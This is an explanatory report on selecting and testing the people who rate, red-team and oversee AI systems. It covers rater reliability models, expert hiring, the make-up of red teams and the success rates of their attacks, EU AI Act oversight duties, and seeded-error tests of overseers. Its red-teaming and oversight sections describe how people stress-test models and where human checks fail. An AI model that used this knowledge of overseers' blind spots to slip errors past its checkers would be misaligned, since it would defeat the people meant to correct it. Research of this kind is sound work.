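Raters can stand in for the designers, who would answer every question themselves if they had time. The designers should then choose people who would give the same answers they would, and can overrule any wrong answers. Raters can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Finally, raters can have authority as representatives of the public, in which case the designers accept the group's decision even if they disagree with it.

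| Question | Raters' role | Whom to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with medical expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would |
| Should the chatbot take sides in a political controversy? | Authority | A representative group, chosen at random |

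Expertise matters most in the first row, where the question has a factual answer. For the lyrics and the political controversy, choosing experts could do harm. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive but removes raters who disagree with a panel of specialists, the ratings will reflect what the specialists find offensive. But even the extension role can require expertise. Coyne argues that designers who want true answers should choose people who can recognise the truth rather than people who agree with them.

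One answer often raises several of these questions. A reply about a painkiller might give the wrong dose in a kind tone. A rater who can only say which of two replies is better then has to weigh the dose against the tone. Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality from people suited to judge it, but acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

### The expertise problem

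Researchers often describe a rater's reliability with a single number, β (beta). If answer A is truly better than answer B by an amount Δ (delta), the probability that the rater prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

A rater with a β of 0 chooses at random. The probability of choosing the better answer rises with β and with the gap between the answers. The reward model formula given earlier is the same one with β set to 1 for everybody, which treats all raters as equally reliable on every subject.

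That assumption can distort what an AI learns. Suppose a correct medical answer is better than a wrong one by 1, and a polite reply is better than a rude one by the same amount. The raters know about manners but not much about medicine, so their β is 1 for politeness and 0.2 for medicine. They prefer the polite reply 73% of the time but the correct medical answer only 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices with β set to 1 for both will give medical accuracy a fifth of the weight it gives politeness.

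A rater's reliability, β, varies between people and, for the same person, between topics, so the developer has to find out who is reliable on what. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) named this difficulty in *The Expertise Problem*. They simulated four raters with different specialities and used their feedback to train virtual agents to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. The agents scored an average of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking when the rater for each question was chosen at random, and 756 and 890 when the most expert rater was chosen. The walking result is more convincing because the balancing scores varied a lot between the five runs. The software knew every rater's β in advance, so the experiment shows how much that knowledge would help, but not how to get it.

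Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe a way to estimate β. The developer takes a pair of answers, one known to be better, and records the share of the time P that each rater prefers the better one. Then

βΔ = ln[P/(1 − P)]

This gives about 1.0 for a rater who is right 73% of the time and 2.9 for one who is right 95% of the time. Since Δ is the same for both, the developer can tell that the more accurate rater's β is about three times as high without knowing Δ. Real people would remember a pair they had already seen, so a developer would need many pairs of similar difficulty, with a separate set for each topic.

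### Why a less reliable rater can be more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable rater can sometimes teach the AI more than a more reliable one, so a developer should not always ask the most reliable rater available. The table shows how often raters with two levels of reliability would choose the better answer.

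| True gap (Δ) | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 88% | Nearly 100% |

A rater's choices are most informative about the size of the gap between two answers when the rater finds the comparison fairly hard. When the gap is 1 or 2, the rater with a β of 10 almost always picks the better answer, so the developer learns which answer is better but not by how much. The rater with a β of 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is smaller, so the developer can estimate its size from how often that rater is wrong. When the gap is 0.1 or 0.2, the rater with a β of 10 gives more information about its size.

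How much more valuable one thing is than another can change which option is best. Freedman and colleagues give the example of software that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. At conference X, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% are about theory. At conference Y, 20% are about applications and 80% are about benchmarks. A benchmark paper is worth 5 to the student and a theory paper is worth 1. If an application paper is worth 8, X is the better choice, averaging 6.6 per paper to Y's 5.6. If it is worth 6, Y is better, averaging 5.2 to X's 5.0. Even a professor who never made a mistake would rank the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so the ranking wouldn't be enough to determine which conference the software should recommend.

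Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated restaurant guide with 21 raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the rater likely to be most informative each time worked better than always choosing the most reliable one. The software mostly selected reliable raters at first, to identify which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

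### Why this doesn't favour middling raters

These results don't mean that developers should hire people with middling knowledge, because the formula assumes that mistakes are random. Under that assumption, even unreliable raters choose the better answer more than half the time if β is above zero, so enough ratings will eventually show which answer is better. But over-trust is a systematic error that pushes many people towards the same wrong answer.

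Extending the formula shows the difference. Suppose the right answer is better by 1 point, but a rater gives the wrong answer 1.5 extra points for sounding confident, so the wrong answer looks better by 0.5. The rater then chooses the right answer 38% of the time with a β of 1, but only 12% of the time with a β of 4. With this bias, a higher β makes the rater wrong more often and, as with voting, adding similar raters doesn't help. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out systematic biases and treats each rater's β as known and constant.

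Developers can also ask raters how much better one answer is than another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let raters record how strongly they preferred an answer, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences. People may use such a scale differently, but a specialist who writes "much better" tells the developer which answer is better and gives some idea of by how much, so the developer doesn't have to infer the gap from raters' mistakes.

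### When is a specialist worth the money?

A cheaper rater may be better value than a more reliable specialist. Suppose Pia has a β of 1 and charges $1 per comparison, while Quinn, a specialist, has a β of 3 and charges $5. If their errors are random, estimating the gap between two kinds of answer with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/[β²P(1 − P)] comparisons, where P is the rater's probability of choosing the better one.

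| True gap | Comparisons by Pia | Cost | Comparisons by Quinn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 509 | $509 | 246 | $1,230 |
| 0.2 | 404 | $404 | 49 | $245 |

Pia is better value than Quinn when the difference is large, but not when it is small. If Pia, like the public, tends to favor confident wrong answers, collecting more of her comparisons won't correct that bias, and Quinn may be worth hiring at almost any price.

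Freedman and colleagues developed active teacher selection, a method that makes this trade-off automatically. At each step, the software either acts on what it has learned or pays to ask a particular rater another question. It plans several steps ahead, so it can pay for an expensive opinion now if that is likely to improve many later decisions. In simulated versions of the conference problem, it earned more than methods that collected all their feedback at the start. It also did better when it could choose the rater than when it was assigned one at random.

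Another simulation used Covid tests in place of raters. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test, the most accurate, $62. The software identified the best vaccine without running many expensive tests. A strategy that ran no tests scored slightly higher during the trial because it saved money, but it never identified the best vaccine.

These problems were small enough for the software to keep track of the possible values, which would be much harder when training a large language model. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could be biased against people from some backgrounds, so that the software asks them less often. This would be especially harmful when raters are meant to represent the public. If a phrase offends only members of a minority group, they will look unreliable even though they reported their own reactions correctly. It is therefore safest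 to estimate β only from questions with a factual answer.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

The best-documented examples of how laboratories screened raters are now more than four years old. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They chose them using four criteria:

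- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic or sexual;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of AI answers;
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- the candidate's own view of which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and a score of at least 6 for the written answers, but didn't apply these minimums strictly. Coyne classes this as mainly the extension role, because the researchers said they were aligning the AI to their own preferences.

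None of the criteria directly tested whether candidates could spot a plausible false statement. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when rating answers for training, and reversed this order only for the final evaluation. A contractor who followed the training instructions could have rewarded a useful-looking answer that contained an error.

The contractors who passed the screening agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and another group that OpenAI had hired without screening agreed about 77% of the time. Agreement between raters is a poor test of their skill, because people who all preferred the longer answer would agree every time. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the unscreened group was better.

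Bai and colleagues used a simpler method. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of their data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations with the AI, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. The raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anyone could have found the broken links by clicking them, so here the raters needed expertise less than they needed instructions and time to check.

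Better instructions can also raise agreement. *BeaverTails* (2023) had 70 full-time crowdworkers label answers as harmful or harmless. The researchers attributed early disagreements to overly simple criteria, and more detailed criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement in the batches they inspected rose from between 60% and 70% to about 90%. This shows that the crowdworkers learned to apply the researchers' idea of harm, but it doesn't show that the idea was correct.

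### The move to specialists

Developers now pay many professionals to help train AI. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网 (Ifeng), explains why. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software was an exception, because a computer can test whether a program works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write detailed criteria for good work.

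Mercor, a company that supplies this kind of data, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) report that start-ups are paying professionals to teach AI to do their jobs.

Specialists can be expensive. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruiting company, lists pay from $15 an hour for beginners to more than $500 for specialists. At those extremes, an hour of a specialist's work costs as much as 33 hours of a beginner's. The guide also repeats Time magazine's estimate that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on data produced by people.

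Raters chosen for their expertise can still miss errors when tired, so working conditions also matter. Ifeng describes one worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who had been a journalist and then worked in content marketing. An AI interviewed her about her CV. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, along with ideal answers and lists of what made them ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. The company cancelled the project within days. Katya then rated chatbot conversations until she was too tired to continue.

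Instead of choosing between two answers, an expert can write criteria for a good one. A pharmacist might write that a good answer about ibuprofen must warn people with kidney disease, and an AI could then check thousands of answers for the warning. This applies the pharmacist's knowledge to many more answers than rating them one at a time, but any mistake or omission in the criteria affects all of those answers too. A second pharmacist can read the criteria and notice what is missing. It is much harder to tell what a rater overlooked when they recorded only a preference for answer A.

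Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, explain how the company Forum AI chooses experts for this work. The company requires knowledge of the subject but doesn't consider it enough. It prefers people whose jobs involve having their conclusions challenged, such as analysts and investigators, and gives every candidate practice cases to see how carefully they reason. It also chooses experts with different viewpoints. The experts judge real AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews, and the company uses these interviews to write standards for an AI judge to apply.

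Two experts who used Forum AI's standards to judge the neutrality of AI-written news answers had an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI judges built on those standards matched the experts' verdicts on news sources much better than ordinary AI models did. But Forum AI was testing its own product and used its own experts' verdicts as the right answers. The results suggest that an AI can learn experts' standards, but not that the experts judged better than careful non-experts would have.

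Goldfarb and colleagues also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuitions are trustworthy when their field has patterns to learn and they have had long practice with feedback. A radiologist who regularly sees biopsy results gets that feedback, while someone who forecasts politics decades ahead may not. A developer could therefore ask candidates how often they find out at work that they were wrong, which may reveal more than how long they have had the job.

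### What tools and procedures add

Better tools may improve ratings as much as better raters do. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three ways for people to choose the better of two AI answers. In the simplest, people saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw AI-written notes on the type of task, what a good answer needed and how to judge that particular case. In the full version, they followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and other AI models. They had to search the web when checking facts and get an AI to run any code, but they had to make the final judgment themselves rather than simply copy an AI's choice.

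The researchers trained a reward model on the results of each method and averaged its scores on several standard tests.

| Method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 71.0 | |
| People alone | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| People with AI-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| People with notes, tools and the full procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

In a related experiment, AI models that selected the training data without human help improved the score by only 0.1. People and tools together did much better than either alone.

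The same people used all three methods, so differences between raters can't explain the result. But they judged a different set of answers with each method, and before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain for people alone may be noise, but the gain from the full procedure is too large to explain this way. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the compulsory checks.

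The result is more encouraging than that of Recchia and colleagues, whose freelancers did no better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers. This may be because those freelancers began with a single answer and became more confident in it, while the Skywork raters had to compare two. The Skywork experiment also measured the quality of the reward model, not how often people were right. It didn't compare specialists with beginners, so it doesn't show whether tools help beginners catch up or help specialists even more.

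### Whom to hire

The four views of expertise would lead a developer to spend money on different things.

| View | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| A little AI knowledge is the most dangerous amount | Test what candidates know about how AI fails, and don't assume that a short course on AI will help |
| Skill in the task steadily improves error-catching | Test candidates on the subject without AI help, and hire the best |
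| Expertise protects little | Pay for time, tools and compulsory checks, and test specialists as thoroughly as anyone else |
| The mix of people matters most | Hire people likely to make different mistakes, and have them judge independently |

The four recommendations conflict less than the views behind them. All four allow testing candidates on answers that contain known mistakes, in the subject they will rate, and repeating the test when the AI improves. None supports relying on job titles, candidates' self-assessments or how often raters agree. A developer could also follow all four together by testing candidates on both the subject and AI, giving those who pass good tools, and collecting several independent ratings of each answer.

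The two views conflict over some candidates. For example, a pharmacist might be excellent at spotting wrong doses but have only a passing interest in AI. On the first view, the pharmacist may trust the AI too much, while on the second they are close to ideal. The developer should probably hire them, because the evidence for task skill is stronger and general trust in AI matters less when a rater chooses between two answers from the same AI. If the pharmacist will approve answers one at a time, the developer should first check that they reject answers often enough. But if the question is whether a chatbot should take a position on assisted dying, the pharmacist should have no more say than any other member of a representative group.

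## Choosing red-teamers and overseers, and testing them

Red-teamers and overseers both look for an AI's mistakes, but a red team succeeds if any member finds a failure, while an overseer often has to judge an output alone. An employer should therefore choose red-teamers as a group and test each overseer individually.

### Why a varied red team can find more

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a full view of the ways a system could cause harm. A failure counts even if only one person finds it, whereas in a majority vote the others would overrule that person.

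Suppose an AI has 100 failures, 20 in each of five areas: computer security, medicine, law, regional slang and the problems of teenagers. One team consists of five security experts, each of whom finds 60% of the security failures and 5% of the rest. The other team has one less skilled person from each area, each of whom finds 40% of the failures in their own area and 5% of the rest. If people search independently, the chance that a team finds a failure is 1 minus the chance that everybody misses it. The security experts' chance of finding any given security failure is therefore 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%.

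| | Five security experts | Varied team |
|---|---|---|
| Average found by each person | 16 | 12 |
| Security failures the team finds (of 20) | 20 | 10 |
| Other failures the team finds (of 80) | 18 | 41 |
| Total | 38 | 51 |

The security experts do better individually but mostly find the same failures. The fifth expert finds 12 security failures on average, and the other four have already found nearly all of them.

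The five security experts would find more failures than the varied team if more than about 37% of all failures concerned security. A developer rarely knows that share in advance, so it makes sense to start with a varied team and add specialists in the areas where failures turn up.

A developer can have two teams search separately to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 40 failures and the other finds 30, including 20 of the same ones. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams have missed about 10. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same blind spots, so it works best when the teams are very different from each other.

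### Professionals, subject experts and the public

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research which found that most red-teamers at AI companies have limited skills in languages, culture, history, law and ethics. The paper recommends mixed teams, in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model and subject specialists judge what could happen in practice.

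Many professionals are also new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had under a year of experience, and their average age was 26. The interviews suggest that companies often miss subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, found a similar gap in interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. The practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out who the user was and what situation the user was in.

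Subject experts can fill some of these gaps. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop in which 46 people formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinician. They looked for realistic medical questions that an AI answered in a potentially harmful way, since a developer might not recognise the danger. The organisers retested all the questions two to four months later to see whether the failures remained. But because every group had a clinician, the workshop can't show how many failures the other participants would have missed without one.

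People can also know a lot about a harm because they have experienced it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a model to produce harmful output. Of their 82 attempts, 52 (63%) succeeded, 16 failed and 14 had unclear results. The work was hard on them. They rated effort highest of six aspects of workload, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. The study doesn't show whether they did better than other people would have, because nobody from outside these groups took part.

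The largest public exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe was open to any adult living in the US, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and TV guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew the team for a second exercise from the 30 people with the highest scores, who came from a wide range of backgrounds and disciplines. Choosing red-teamers by score is better than choosing them by job title, but a high score can mislead if others found the same failures. Someone who finds four new failures adds more than someone who finds 12 that the rest of the team also found. Organisers could instead pick the top scorer first, then keep adding whoever found the most failures that the people already chosen had missed.

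None of these studies gave novices, people with intermediate skill and experts the same model to test under the same instructions, so they can't show whether success at red-teaming rises steadily with expertise or dips in the middle. Someone told to find failures expects some to exist, which should make general trust in AI less of a problem. But people with a little knowledge might still search in too few places, like the chatbot user who decides that only dates need checking.

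Someone also has to judge whether an apparent failure is real, and expertise matters more than variety for that job. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that lay people may not know enough to judge the danger of a technical text about nuclear reactors or computer security. In the data it analyses, prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart. A developer could therefore have a varied group search for failures and specialists check what the group finds.

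Imagining a different kind of user may be a less expensive alternative to recruiting one. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps red-teamers do this. The 11 red-teamers who tried it worked more effectively overall when they used its automated suggestions. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person as the imagined user than when they described that user from the outside. However, a red-teamer who imagines being a nurse can draw only on what they and the AI already know about nursing.

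Red-teaming shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will, so *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining it with field tests, in which people use the system normally.

### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Even a well-chosen team may find only what its instructions point to. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 accounts of red-teaming by people and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and from asking for any bad behaviour to naming one precise risk. The expertise that organisers required ranged from none to a professional licence.

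The researchers then took five real sets of instructions written for people and had an AI rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same AI followed each version and made 100 attempts to get harmful output from each of five models, and a different AI judged whether the attempts succeeded. The table shows the success rates.

| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Medium | Precise |
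|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall success rate falls and then rises as the instructions become more precise, but only psychological harm accounts for the rise. For the other two kinds of harm, success falls steadily.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). The evidence for these two effects is weaker because the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack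 (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that red-teamers weren't asked to look for.

No people took part in the attacks, so the experiment can't show whether novices and experts respond differently to instructions. The success rate also doesn't measure the range of failures found. A red-teamer who finds one failure and triggers it 100 times has a success rate of 100%. Examples might raise the success rate but narrow the range of failures found, if people copy them instead of thinking of something new. A developer who has recruited a varied team should probably give it some broad instructions, so that its members can use what they know.

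### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseers between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to make effective oversight possible. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
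- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore or overrule an output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

Neither article defines competence. Most of the list in Article 14 is about knowing the particular AI system, and it doesn't require the overseer of a brain-scan tool to be able to read a brain scan. Employers can treat this skill as part of competence, and the medical studies suggest they should.

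For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately. If two people each catch 60% of false matches and judge independently, 16% will get past both. More will get through if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

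The same regulation weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them learn about it. If people with a little AI knowledge do trust AI too much, a short course that satisfies this duty could make some staff worse at catching errors.

### Can a credential show competence?

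Documents can prove some of what Article 26 requires. A job description can show that an overseer has the authority to overrule the AI, and a certificate can show that they took a course. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart doesn't show how well the overseers do their job.

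Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with practical tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might include whether the overseer knows about automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much. But people who know about the bias can still have it. Explaining its two kinds of error to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that awareness is hard to enforce by law, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the context in which people use the system.

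The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a real, positive effect, for instance by preventing harm. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues for testing, in each high-risk application, whether people can use an AI's good advice and correct its bad advice. Langer and colleagues describe a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and overrule the AI correctly.

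Such tests are expensive and require people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply in another, and it isn't clear how often to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues suggest using a practical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. A checklist rarely gives a clear enough answer about competence, because no item on it measures how many errors a person catches.

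### Testing overseers with seeded errors

An employer can run a simple version of this test with seeded errors:

1. Collect outputs from the current version of the AI and have specialists establish which ones are correct.
2. Hide known errors among the correct outputs, including omissions as well as false statements.
3. Have the candidate check everything with the tools and time they would have at work.
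4. Calculate the catch rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).
5. Repeat the test when the AI changes, using the new version's mistakes.

The AI's own mistakes are the most realistic errors to plant in a test. If there are too few of them, a specialist can alter a correct output, for example by changing a dose. This also helps when the AI knows more than the specialist, because the specialist knows where the error is without having to find it. But errors made this way may be easier to spot than the AI's own, or different in other ways. If the employer plants errors in real work, someone must also remove them before they do harm.

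The scores measure whether people notice and report errors, but an overseer may also have to stop a running system. Employers should have overseers practise this separately, with their own manager present, because a junior employee who would flag an error in a test may hesitate to shut down a system that the whole department is using.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose one candidate would catch 40% of errors in the long run and another would catch 60%. An employer hires anyone who catches more than half of the seeded errors. The table shows the chance that the weaker candidate passes by luck, which is also the chance that the stronger candidate fails.

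| Seeded errors | Chance of the wrong decision about each candidate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 27% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 41 | 10% |
| 65 | 5% |

The last figure comes from the formula

n = 1.645² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1²

where 1.645 is the point on the standard bell curve above which 5% of it lies, and 0.1 is the distance between each candidate's true catch rate and the pass mark.

Showing that one candidate is better than the other takes more seeds, because luck affects both scores. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the employer would need to give each candidate about

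(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² = 94

seeded errors. A quick test with ten seeds can identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not much else.

Even 65 seeds may be too few if they include several kinds of error. Beck's crowdworkers were good at spotting wrong digits but poor at spotting misapplied rules, and an average score would have hidden the difference. An employer who wants a separate pass mark for each kind of error needs about 65 seeds of each.

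The proportion of seeded errors matters too. If they make up a fifth of the outputs, a candidate has to check 325 outputs to see 65 of them. If they make up 2%, which may be closer to the AI's real error rate, the candidate has to check 3,250. People have good reason to object more readily when errors are common, so the shorter test may not show how a candidate would perform at the real error rate.

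Dana, from the earlier examples, has a sensitivity of 1.68. To make the fewest total mistakes, her best criterion is about 0.8 in the short test, where 20% of outputs are wrong, and 2.3 at work, where 2% are. She would then catch about 51% of the errors in the test but only 7% at work. The short test can measure how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones, but not how readily she will object on an ordinary day. The employer could use the test for hiring, then scatter a few seeds through her real work over several months to measure her criterion on the job.

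### What to do about a low score

A low catch rate can have two causes, which need different remedies. Suppose Rosa and Sven each check 100 seeded errors and 100 correct outputs.

| Checker | Catch rate (H) | False alarm rate (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 45% | 3% | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Sven | 60% | 45% | 0.38 | −0.06 |

Sven catches more errors, but he also rejects almost half of the correct outputs. If the employer told him to object less often, he would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors. The employer needs somebody else unless better tools help Sven recognise errors.

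Rosa is the better choice, even though she would have failed a test with a pass mark of 50%. She recognises errors quite well but rarely objects, much like Hugo in the earlier example or the teaching experts in Dong's experiment. If she lowered her criterion to 0.3, she would catch about 72% of errors and wrongly object to about 12% of correct outputs.

Feedback might help her do that. An employer who plants errors can point out the ones she missed, which she might otherwise never hear about. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. What people learned beforehand and how the material looked during the task both significantly affected how well they found errors. Neither experiment tested months of feedback on missed planted errors, though. Feedback can also mislead people, as it did the physicians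 in Vinas's experiment.

Incentives could work in the same way. Suppose a proportion p of outputs are wrong, and a checker earns V times as much for catching an error as they lose for a false alarm. The criterion that earns them the most is

c = ln[(1 − p)/(pV)] / d′

If 2% of outputs are wrong, Rosa's best criterion is 0.3 when V is about 29, so the employer might pay her $29 for each seeded error she catches and deduct $1 for each false alarm. If the payment and the deduction were equal, her best criterion would be about 2.2, and she would catch only about 9% of errors. Bonuses for overall accuracy could therefore encourage checkers to let errors through.

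Real people may respond less reliably to incentives. Bonuses didn't stop the freelancers in Recchia's study from becoming more confident in wrong answers, and formal accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier's study. But neither study paid people specifically for catching errors.

An employer can also ask checkers to decide before they see the AI's answer. This gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's, and it probably explains why the planted errors did so little damage to the teaching experts' own ratings. But everyone in the Swedish eardrum study answered first, and wrong advice still misled many of them. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment also answered first, but they mostly ignored good advice as well as bad. None of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so they don't measure how much deciding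 first helps. Deciding first also takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, so an employer may be able to do this only for a sample of outputs or for the most dangerous decisions.

The evidence for training is also mixed. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but training wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Hong's students became more overconfident after five minutes of reading. An employer can test whether a course works by giving it to a random half of the checkers and comparing the two halves on new seeded cases.

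### When checkers learn to spot the seeds

Checkers may learn to recognise planted errors rather than errors in general. If every planted error is a changed number, a checker who looks only at numbers will score very well. Feedback makes this more likely because it shows checkers what planted errors look like, and bonuses do too because they reward checkers for finding more of them.

Employers can make seeded errors harder to recognize by using the AI's real mistakes, changing the seeds often and having several people write them. They should also check whether checkers' scores on the seeds match how well they catch real errors. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the seeds. A specialist then carefully reviews 1,000 ordinary AI outputs that the same checker reviewed, including the ones the checker accepted. If the specialist finds 20 real errors and the checker had caught eight of them, the checker's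 catch rate on real errors is 40%, half the rate on the test.

With 20 real errors, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so this method reveals only large gaps. The specialist may also miss errors that the checker missed, which would make the checker look better than they are. A reviewer with a different background is less likely to miss the same errors.
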